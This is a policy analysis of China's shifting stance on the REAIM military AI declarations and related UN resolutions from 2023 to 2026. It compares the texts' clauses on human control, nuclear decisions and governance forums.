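# China's split stance on the REAIM military AI declarations, 2023–2024

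## What China endorsed at The Hague in February 2023

Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of international summits on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence. China endorsed the political text of the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. It attended the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse the Blueprint for Action, which about sixty other states supported. China may have changed its position between the summits, or it may have faced a different kind of text. Determining which requires knowing what it agreed to in The Hague.

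### Why the summit took place outside the UN

Much of the public debate about military AI concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, but armed forces also use AI for many other purposes. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) lists systems that help commanders make decisions, systems that combine intelligence and surveillance data, and systems for payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion. Software that ranks possible targets for an officer can influence whom the officer attacks, even though it doesn't fire a weapon itself.

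States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. The CCW's expert group works by consensus, so one state can block a formal decision. The group produced 11 non-binding principles in 2019. Since then, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey published for the American Society of International Law, it has not even agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Its mandate does not cover other military uses of AI.

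REAIM originated in a motion that the Dutch member of parliament Koopmans put forward in April 2019. The Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), a file of the Dutch lower house, includes two letters in which the foreign and defence ministers discussed the summit. In the first, from January 2023, they explained its format. Because AI is developed largely in the civilian world, they wrote, governments needed to talk with companies, universities and civil society as well as with each other. In the second, from June 2023, they described REAIM as broader than the CCW talks in Geneva and not an alternative forum for formal decisions on autonomous weapons. South Korea agreed to co-host the summit at the Netherlands' request. Around 2,000 people from more than 100 countries attended, including 80 state delegations. The organisers did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine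 the year before.

States that endorsed the Call to Action declared political support for it. They took on no legal duty and their parliaments had nothing to ratify, although news reports often said that countries had "signed" it. A state can therefore endorse one summit's text and refuse the next without breaching any obligation. Endorsement does put a government's position on record, where others can quote it back. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describe the REAIM texts as unenforceable but useful as a guide to what countries regard as the critical concerns.

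### The 25 points

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has a short preamble and 25 numbered points. In most of the first 16, endorsers acknowledge, recognise, note or "see a need", in terms that a government with an ambitious military AI programme can accept. They recognise that AI could reduce harm to civilians (point 2), that they cannot fully anticipate the effects of introducing it (point 3), and that military personnel should understand the limits of the systems they use, including possible biases in the data (point 13). They also recognise that a state that adopts AI too late may end up at a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it too early, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm (point 8).

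The later points are mostly invitations. Endorsers invite states to build knowledge through research and training (point 18) and to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles (point 19). They ask researchers to study how humans and machines work together, and companies to share good practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The points set no deadlines and no minimum content for a national strategy, and a state that never writes one breaks no commitment.

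The few remaining passages address endorsers' own future conduct, and two of them matter most. In point 6 of the REAIM text, endorsers promise to work to keep humans "responsible and accountable" for decisions that armed forces make with the help of AI. This commits them to an effort to preserve human responsibility, which is different from human control. A commander can be accountable for a strike on a target that software selected, so a rule requiring a person to approve every attack would demand more. Point 12 comes closer to such a rule because it concerns safeguards and human oversight, but endorsers only "reiterate the importance" of both.

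Point 17 commits endorsers to "continuing the global dialogue" on responsible military AI and to involving companies, researchers and civil society in it. It does not name REAIM as the venue. China could meet this commitment by attending the Seoul summit, and arguably by joining talks elsewhere, whether or not it agreed with the next document.

The words "nuclear" and "weapon" do not appear in the Call. It does not address AI in nuclear command and control (the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces), although the organisers included a session on that subject in their programme. Endorsers accepted no limit on any class of weapon and no reporting or inspection, so nobody has a means of checking whether they comply. The preamble lists unintended escalation among the world's concerns about military AI, but none of the 25 points contains a measure against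 it.

### Who endorsed it, and the complaint that it was weak

Counts of the endorsers differ. The official record is the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories*. The ministers wrote "almost 60" in April 2023, then in June put the number at more than 50 and referred parliament to that list. Just Security's March 2023 analysis, *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, counted 57 states, as did the American Society of International Law survey. The better number to use is 57, because it fits both of the ministers' descriptions, while the "more than 60" in a Reuters report published in the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* does not.

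The 57 endorsing states included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa took part in the summit but did not endorse the text, even though it was mild. Several of these are large states outside the Western alliances, so China's endorsement could not be taken for granted.

Critics found the call to action too mild. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, objected that states could develop military AI however they liked as long as they called it responsible. CGTN's *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) quoted her asking, "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" The Stop Killer Robots campaign, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, also called the commitments weak.

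The Dutch government faced much the same complaint at home. In *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023), the member of parliament Hammelburg asked why the summit had not aimed for a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons. The ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren, replied that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to raise the subject's profile and contribute to stronger regulation in time. They saw little support for negotiating a ban outside the CCW. They added that all the major military powers belong to that convention, and that a treaty without them might well be ineffective.

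This reply does not answer Dorsey's objection, since the ministers never suggested that the Call could be enforced. They were defending an approach that seeks broad participation first and rules later. The summit succeeded by that standard, and in their June letter to the Tweede Kamer the ministers singled out the support of the United States and China, which they called "the two most important players". But because the text was designed to attract such broad support, a country's endorsement is weak evidence of what it would accept in a stricter one.

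### What the Chinese delegation said

Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, led the Chinese delegation and spoke in the summit's high-level segment on 16 February. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and the Shanghai news site Shine carried his remarks. According to Shine's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*, Tan said that military uses of AI concern the common security of mankind and need a united response. He said that states should follow international law and ethics and respect human dignity, and that China opposed "seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and "man-made barriers" in science and technology.

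Tan also asked states to treat the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and to give developing countries a stronger voice. The request was pointed, because two governments had organised the summit outside the UN and China endorsed its outcome that same day. The Call to Action does not mention the United Nations. Neither outlet quoted Tan on why China endorsed it, so any account of the motive is inference.

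### China's position paper of 2021

Tan reminded the summit that China had submitted two papers to the UN, one on regulating military AI and one on the ethics of AI. China presented the military paper in December 2021 at a CCW review conference in Geneva. Li Song, then China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, called it the country's first proposal to regulate military AI and the first paper of its kind under the convention (Xinhua, 2021).

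The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has eight headings, from strategic security to international cooperation. Under each, China lists what "countries" need to do. The table compares the paper's main positions with those in the Call to Action.

| Subject | China's paper, 2021 | Call to Action, 2023 |
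|---|---|---|
| Human role | Humans are the final subject of responsibility; relevant weapon systems must be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time | Endorsers will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable |
| Pace of adoption | Avoid premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences | Premature adoption may cause harm; late adoption may bring a disadvantage |
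| Training | Train operators | Personnel should understand their systems, which requires education and training |
| Military advantage | Major countries above all should not seek absolute advantage | No equivalent |
| Developing countries | Developed countries should help them build governance capacity | International exchange should help them benefit from AI and manage its risks |
| Future rules | A universal international regime, with norms based on broad consensus | Continued dialogue and national frameworks |
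| Access to technology | Remove "man-made barriers" | No equivalent |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific provision | No specific provision |

China had used stronger language on the human role in 2021 than it endorsed in 2023, so it had already recommended to everyone what point 6 asked for. It had also already recommended training and caution about premature use. The Dutch regarded the involvement of companies and researchers as the purpose of the format, and China had likewise welcomed technology enterprises, research institutes and social organisations into governance in its 2021 paper.

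The Chinese paper's stronger wording carries less weight because the paper only makes recommendations, without defining "human control" or providing a means of verification. It also assumes that countries will keep "developing advanced weapon systems". Beijing asked states to show restraint in building and using such weapons but did not call for a general ban.

The two texts differ mostly on politics between states. The Call does not mention absolute military advantage, technology barriers or a universal regime. Tan raised the first two from the podium and pressed the case for the UN, while endorsing a document without them. If China made a concession in The Hague, it was probably to endorse a process outside its preferred forum, in return for a text that committed it to very little. Just Security's analysis from the following month left open whether China would help develop the idea of responsible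 military AI or seek a different approach.

### The American declaration that China did not join

At the same summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, presented it on 16 February and said the United States was open to working with any country interested in joining. Neither document refers to the other, and a state could endorse either alone.

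Neither the Declaration nor the Call to Action is legally binding, but the Declaration is much more specific. The launch version listed 12 practices, including human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The revised version of November 2023 lists ten measures and omits the nuclear practice. States should, for example, have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, test systems across their whole life cycle, and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states also declare that they "will" implement the measures and release appropriate information about how they do so. The Call to Action contains no such pledge. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, still challenged the United States to define the "appropriate" levels of human judgment it proposed for weapons and to start negotiating binding law.

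China never joined the Declaration. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, and the total had reached 45 when the South China Morning Post noted China's absence that month. The total was 54 by the first plenary meeting in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and 58 by late November of that year.

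China could have stayed out of the Declaration because of its concrete measures, its American sponsorship, or both. The Declaration grew out of the Pentagon's and NATO's own principles, and Washington convened the meetings of its endorsers. China's absence is therefore weak evidence that Beijing will support general language but refuse concrete measures. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reported in February 2026 that follow-up work on the Declaration stopped after the US administration changed in 2025.

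## What the Seoul Blueprint added and how China responded

The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, nineteen months after the first. South Korea hosted it with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The summit produced the Blueprint for Action, which goes further than the Call to Action by covering subjects the earlier text left out, including nuclear weapons. But it is no more binding, and the two texts differ less than some headlines suggested. China had endorsed the Call to Action but declined to endorse the Blueprint.

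### Who attended and who endorsed

The organisers held regional consultations in the first half of 2024, with workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago and an online event for Europe and North America. The summit drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, according to a Korea Herald report carried in Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). They included 38 ministers and vice-ministers. The Korea Times (2024) noted that the organisers had left Russia out for the second time running.

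The best figure for the number of endorsers is 61. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives this total, without listing the names, in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), and the Dutch ministers repeated it in a December 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer. Palayer and Bruun (2025) count 63 in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook. The Blueprint invites further states to join, so two late endorsements could account for the difference, but Palayer and Bruun do not say so.

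Estimates of how many governments did not endorse the text also vary. Lee put the number at roughly 30 in the Reuters report *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, which fits the South Korean ministry's count of more than 90 governments at the ministerial roundtable on the second day. According to Lee's earlier report, *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*, all 96 countries sent government representatives, which would put the number at 35. Either way, it was about a third of the governments present.

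India and Israel endorsed neither the Call to Action nor the Blueprint. CENJOWS's *AI in Warfare*, from an Indian military think tank, describes India's approach as "wait and watch", though it mistakenly names China among the Seoul endorsers. China, unlike India and Israel, had supported the first text. So had Malaysia, which is on the Government of the Netherlands (2023) list of endorsers for The Hague. But RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary by the Singapore researcher Manoj Harjani, found that only three Southeast Asian countries, Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines, had endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025. Pakistan and Ukraine endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul, although neither is on the list for The Hague.

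### The two texts compared

The REAIM (2024) Blueprint has 20 points under three headings: the impact of AI on peace and security, the implementation of responsible AI, and future governance. The table shows the main differences, with point numbers in brackets.

| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No provision | Human control and involvement are "especially crucial" in actions critical to decisions on nuclear use (5) |
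| Access to military AI | No provision | Control and security measures should keep harmful capabilities from "irresponsible actors" (6) |
| Human role | Endorsers will work to keep humans responsible and accountable (6); oversight is important (12) | Responsibility can never pass to machines (9c); human involvement includes measures on judgement and control over the use of force (9e) |
| Testing and oversight | Adoption without enough testing may cause harm (8) | Endorsers commit to discuss testing, verification, national oversight and accountability (10) |
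| Legal reviews and confidence-building | States should exchange good practices (14) | Endorsers encourage legal reviews, confidence-building and risk reduction (11) |
| Other initiatives | Endorsers welcome them without naming any (5, 20) | The list includes the US-led Political Declaration, the CCW expert group and UN bodies (19) |
| Freedom to develop AI | Late adoption may bring a military disadvantage (8) | Work on responsible AI should not hamper research (12); governance should be flexible and realistic (18) |

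In point 5, endorsers first stress the need to stop AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In the second half, the nuclear clause, they call for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the clause well beyond the launch order to earlier work, such as judging whether a warning of an attack is real. Under this wording, a government could still use AI in that work to analyse radar data or satellite images, as long as people controlled the critical steps.

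The change is mixed on the human role outside nuclear forces. The Call's endorsers had promised to work to keep humans responsible. In Seoul they acknowledged that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", which is a firmer principle but doesn't commit them to any action. Point 9(e) is the first REAIM clause to connect human control with the use of force, but it calls only for "appropriate" measures, which each state can define for itself. China had asked for more in its 2021 position paper.

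Point 6 has no precedent in the Call, and it does not define "irresponsible actors". The phrase presumably covers terrorist groups, but a government could also apply it to a rival state and cite it to support export controls. Point 6 does include the condition that the measures should not undermine "equitable access" to the benefits of AI outside the military. But many chips and models have both civilian and military uses, and the text does not explain how to restrict one use without the other.

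The practical measures are mostly in points 10 and 11. Point 10 includes testing protocols, continuous monitoring, training programmes and national oversight mechanisms. It also mentions "verification, validation and accreditation", an engineering term for the process by which an organisation checks that its own system works as specified and approves it for use. In arms control, "verification" usually means that one state checks another's compliance, but nothing in the Blueprint lets one government inspect another's systems.

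Point 11 encourages legal reviews, in which a state checks whether international law would prohibit a new weapon or method of warfare. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires such reviews. Harjani points out in the RSIS commentary that few countries have the capacity to carry them out, and that AI software is harder to assess than a missile. Point 11 also encourages confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information so that rivals are less likely to misread each other.

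Point 19 matters mainly because it lists the Political Declaration, the American text that China never joined, alongside the CCW expert group, the UN Disarmament Commission, the Conference on Disarmament and a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Endorsers acknowledge developments in all of these and stress that they should complement each other. A state could endorse the Blueprint without joining the Declaration, but it would be endorsing a text that treats the Declaration as one legitimate initiative among several. Point 19 also includes the United Nations, but only as one channel among several, whereas Ambassador Tan had wanted it to be the main one.

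### What stayed soft

Endorsers "commit" to something in only three of the 20 points. In point 10 they commit to further discussions and dialogue on the measures listed there, not to adopting them. In point 16 they commit to stronger cooperation on capacity-building, and in point 20 to continuing the dialogue. The other points use verbs such as "affirm", "recognize", "stress" and "encourage".

The Blueprint contains little that would stop a military with ambitious plans for AI, and points 12 and 18 protect governments that want to move quickly. Under point 12, work on responsible AI can proceed in parallel with research, experimentation and innovation and should not hamper them. Point 18 recognises the need for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" to governance.

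The Blueprint is weaker on data than the earlier Call to Action. The Call affirmed that states should set up adequate data protection and quality controls from the early design phase, while point 17 of the Blueprint acknowledges only a need for "further discussions" on the subject. Harjani counts data governance among the Blueprint's three most promising points, but it is hard to see it as an advance on the Call. Harjani's main criticism is more persuasive: the Blueprint offers no guidance on implementation, commits no resources and creates no institution to carry the work forward.

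In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), South Korea's then foreign minister presented the Blueprint as the "collective answer" to the Call to Action. He also called it "just the beginning" and said the next task was to turn its principles into concrete actions.

Some press coverage gave a very different impression of the Blueprint. Fortune published AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), whose headline is wrong because the Blueprint bans nothing and mentions nuclear weapons in only one of its 20 points. The story itself correctly described a non-binding declaration. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) also called the text non-binding, but presented it as a promise to keep nuclear weapons solely under human control.

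A state endorses or declines the Blueprint as a whole, so China's absence does not show what it thought of any single point, including the nuclear clause. Readers of such reports could still easily conclude that the clause kept China out. That suspicion had some background, because according to GZERO Media, the White House had disclosed before the summit that China refused to commit to keeping nuclear decisions in human hands. Two months after Seoul, however, the Chinese and American leaders publicly agreed that humans and not AI should make those decisions.

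### The Dutch minister on the states that held back

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that the 2023 summit had been more about "creating shared understanding" and that governments were now "getting more towards action". Lee reported him as saying that the new document laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make. That overstates what the document contains, because its preamble says that risks need to be "identified, assessed and addressed", but no point describes how to assess them.

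Asked about the states that did not endorse the Blueprint, Brekelmans said that "we will never have the whole world on board". The minister called the question of what to do when "not everyone is complying" a "complicated dilemma". Since the Blueprint is not binding, Brekelmans seems to have been thinking ahead to firmer rules. In a later post on X, quoted in DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024), the minister wrote that there were "no principles and agreements yet" and that these were necessary "to confront countries that break rules".

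Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research was more cautious, calling the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" in the same Reuters report and warning that going "too fast, too soon" could put many countries off. By the third summit, Brekelmans had moved closer to this view. In *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (2026), a speech in A Coruña, the minister urged governments to "stay realistic" about regulation because "perspectives differ, and geopolitics matter".

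### What Beijing said

Ma Shengkun, deputy director general of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led the delegation to Seoul. China also took part in the ministerial roundtable. *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), published by the Chinese Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, summarised Ma's remarks from a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Ma said that all countries, especially major powers, should be prudent in using military AI, respect each other's security concerns, avoid "misperception and miscalculation" and prevent an arms race. He also encouraged states to assess risks, train personnel and apply "graded and specialized management".

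On the day of the endorsement, the Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment. The next day, 11 September, the Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning for details of China's attendance. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), Mao said that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation", that it had set out China's principles of AI governance, and that other parties had received them well. Mao added that China would remain "open and constructive".

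Mao did not mention the Blueprint, and Dragon TV had not asked about it. The transcript records no follow-up from Reuters or AFP, although both asked about other subjects. Mao therefore neither explained the decision nor refused to explain it, and Fox News (2024) was right to report that the reason remained unclear.

Global Times did mention the document, complaining that foreign media, including Reuters, had "hyped" China's failure to back it, but it did not dispute the fact or offer a reason. These Chinese accounts, the South Korean ministry's outcome note and the Korean press reports do not describe any objection to a particular clause or any Chinese proposal for different wording.

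### China's five principles and the Global AI Governance Initiative

Mao listed five principles: a prudent and responsible attitude, developing AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance, and multilateralism. Mao also cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's international infrastructure programme. China sent the Initiative's text to the UN Secretary-General on 23 October. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), the Chinese delegation also pointed to the Initiative at the ministerial roundtable.

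The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI in general, including development, safety, access and military use. The first principle comes from its call for all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. Ma's remarks in Seoul expanded on this and overlap considerably with the Blueprint. Point 3 lists an arms race, miscalculation and escalation among the risks, and point 14 recognises that states have "varying security concerns". The main difference is that the Blueprint places no special responsibility on major powers.

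Under the Initiative, developing AI for good means respecting international law and preventing misuse by terrorists, extremist forces and organised criminals. Points 5 to 7 of the Blueprint address similar issues, although point 7 is more specific, naming international humanitarian and human rights law. The people-centred approach resembles point 9(a), under which AI applications should be "ethical and human-centric". Neither phrase is defined, so the resemblance may not mean much. In particular, neither Mao's answer nor Ma's remarks, as Global Times reported them, mention human control of weapons, which China had called for in 2021.

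Agile governance usually means adjusting rules as a technology changes, which is close to the flexible approach in point 18. The Initiative also proposes testing and assessment based on levels of risk, as Global Times reported in 2023. Ma's "graded" management appears to be the same idea, with stricter treatment for riskier uses. Point 10 of the Blueprint also includes testing but does not grade it by risk.

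Despite using similar language, the Blueprint and China disagree most clearly about multilateralism. The Blueprint's endorsers commit to "global and regional dialogue" and accept a range of forums, including REAIM and the American-led Declaration, while China wanted the UN to lead. Part of the Initiative also conflicts with a possible use of point 6. As IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) quotes it, China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". The wording of point 6 does not rule out measures by a group of allies against a state they considered irresponsible, which would conflict with that position, although measures against terrorists would not. Neither Mao nor Ma raised this objection in their published remarks.

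## How China acted on similar texts from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, China supported a United Nations resolution on military AI put forward by the Netherlands and South Korea, the two governments that began REAIM. China has since taken a position on several more texts and has not simply become less cooperative. The table gives the American position beside each decision because the United States changed course during the same period.

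| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Seoul Blueprint for Action | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear decisions | Agreed | Agreed |
| December 2024 | UN resolution 79/239 on military AI | In favour | In favour |
| December 2025 | UN resolution 80/58 on military AI | In favour | Against |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained, as in 2024 | Against |
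| December 2025 | UN resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command and control | Abstained | Against |
| February 2026 | A Coruña Pathways to Action | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| September 2026 | Communication channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Official readout affirms only human control of AI in general | Treasury secretary described an agreement |

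The two "in favour" entries for China are partly inferred. The UN's summaries of these votes list the states that opposed or abstained, and China is not among them. China is unlikely to have been absent from either vote, because its delegate spoke at the committee meeting that approved the 2024 draft and it abstained on another text on the day of the 2025 vote.

### The resolutions on military AI

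The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. It approved the 2024 draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it. The full Assembly adopted the text on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

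In its nonbinding resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), the UN General Assembly affirms that international law applies to military AI from design to decommissioning. It encourages states to keep discussing the subject and asks the Secretary-General to collect their views in a report.

Much of this resembles the Blueprint that China had just declined to endorse. The preamble refers to safeguards "that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force" and lists an arms race, miscalculation and escalation among the risks. It also favours involving companies, academics and civil society. The Assembly encourages exchanges on responsible military AI without confining them to the UN.

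However, the resolution omits three elements of the Blueprint: the nuclear clause, the mention of the US-led Political Declaration, and the measures to keep military AI from "irresponsible actors". It does list proliferation as a risk, but only to "non-State actors", which cannot apply to a rival government. The forum also differed, since every UN member could vote, including Russia, which the REAIM organisers had not invited. China's vote cannot show which of these differences mattered, but it does make it unlikely that Beijing objects in general to non-binding principles on military AI.

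A year later the Assembly adopted a successor, resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The American delegation had supported the 2024 text. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that the delegation argued the new one risked leading to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology".

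China gave up little by voting in favour, since the main new element was a decision to hold three days of informal talks in Geneva. The vote is therefore better evidence of where Beijing is willing to discuss military AI than of what limits it would accept.

Those talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They did not reach consensus, and Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. Klare does not report a Chinese position. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to work out next steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

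### What China told the UN in 2025

In April 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied to the Secretary-General's request for views with *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). This is the fullest official statement of China's position on military AI since the Seoul summit. It keeps the five principles that the ministry's spokesperson listed in September 2024 and adds detail to them.

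Under the people-centred principle, the ministry restored the 2021 position paper's wording that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", but still did not define those terms. It also repeated the Global AI Governance Initiative's proposal for risk-based testing and asked states to improve their own laws "based on their national conditions".

The passage on multilateralism is milder than Ambassador Tan's request in The Hague that states treat the UN as the main channel. In 2025 the ministry asked states to support the UN in "fulfilling its due role" and welcomed "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties". REAIM might count as such a platform, although it had excluded Russia. The ministry did not mention REAIM. It cited the 2021 paper and the Global AI Governance Initiative as evidence of China's constructive role, but not China's endorsement of the Call to Action.

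The ministry also repeated China's calls in Seoul for risk assessment and training, and asked for measures to reduce proliferation, as long as they did not hinder innovation or the peaceful use of technology. The submission does not mention nuclear command and control.

### Autonomous weapons

China abstained on the Assembly's autonomous weapons resolutions in both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 text passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye also abstained on it, while the United States and Russia voted against.

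This resolution goes further than the ones on military AI in general. The CCW's expert group in Geneva is drafting elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, and the Assembly called on the convention's members to work towards completing them "with a view to future negotiations". A state might abstain over that phrase because it wants to avoid new limits on its weapons, or because it accepts some limits but dislikes the Assembly putting pressure on the Geneva talks.

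In the autumn of 2026, 163 states apparently supported a new autonomous weapons resolution, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but that total does not show how China voted. The full Assembly was voting on that year's disarmament drafts by 4 December, when the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported in Korean that China's own resolution on the peaceful use of technology had again passed by an "overwhelming" margin (*중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과*, 2026). The 2024 version had divided the First Committee, passing by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions. China's latest confirmed votes on the AI resolutions are from December 2025.

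### Three wordings on nuclear weapons

Between September 2024 and December 2025, China had to take a position on three statements about AI and nuclear weapons. The first was the nuclear clause in the Seoul Blueprint. The second was a statement by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then US president, who met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The third was UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The table compares their scope.

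| Stage | Seoul, September 2024 | Lima, November 2024 | Resolution 80/23, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and advice to leaders | Human control and involvement in critical actions | Not covered | Human control and oversight of the systems |
| The decision itself | Human control and involvement | Human control | Human control and oversight; systems must not initiate decisions on their own |
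| Carrying out the order | Human control and involvement in critical actions | Not covered | Human control and oversight of the systems |
| National policy | No request | No request | Nuclear-weapon states should publish one |

Suppose software combines radar and satellite data and reports that missiles are approaching. The president has a few minutes to respond and no other source of information. The Lima wording is satisfied if the president makes the decision, even if no person has checked the report. The Seoul clause would also require people to control the critical steps in assessing the attack. Resolution 80/23 is the broadest of the three because it applies to command, control and communications systems as a whole, not only their critical steps. However, it leaves "control" and "oversight" undefined.

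China accepted only the Lima wording, the narrowest of the three, possibly because Beijing wants to remain free to use AI in early warning and command. But China also negotiated that wording directly with the United States, whereas the Seoul clause closely follows a policy that France and Britain already had. Resolution 80/23 quotes that policy as human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Beijing may have been reluctant to adopt wording written by other nuclear powers, whatever it thought of the substance. It also had to accept or reject the Blueprint as a whole.

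It is even harder to tell from the vote on resolution 80/23 whether a government supports human control. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In it, the Assembly took note of the Lima statement and urged other countries to make similar declarations, yet the United States voted against it and China abstained. France and Britain also voted against it, although the preamble quoted their policy.

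Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, in a January 2026 RSIS commentary, found that all nine nuclear-armed states had either opposed the resolution or abstained. China abstained, while the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty voted against. France, Britain and the United States complained that the resolution left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command systems. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Mennesson and Harjani describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states but do not quote it. Because the Western and Russian objections differed, it is unclear which China shared.

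### The A Coruña summit

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed the Pathways to Action at first. The number had risen to 40 by late February, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45. China and the United States are not on the list, which includes three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan.

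The REAIM Pathways has 28 points, most of them invitations to governments, companies and researchers. Many of the suggestions are more practical than anything in the Blueprint. The Pathways recommends that states write testing requirements into their procurement rules, keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents and train personnel before they use a system in operations. It also encourages them to appoint an official to coordinate work on responsible military AI. Rivals could share information about their policies, consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis and, where national security allows, visit each other's facilities.

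Like the 2024 UN resolution, the Pathways omits three elements of the Blueprint: the nuclear clause, the provision on "irresponsible actors" and the mention of the US-led Political Declaration. It acknowledges both UN resolutions on military AI that China had supported, and it recommends helping developing countries build their capacity. China still did not endorse it. Removing the three elements was therefore not enough to regain China's endorsement, although the new practical measures may have given China other reasons to withhold it.

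Li Chijiang, deputy director-general of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. The ministry's account of Li's remarks, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, does not mention the Pathways. Li repeated the five principles, called on countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", and said relevant weapon systems should always remain under human control.

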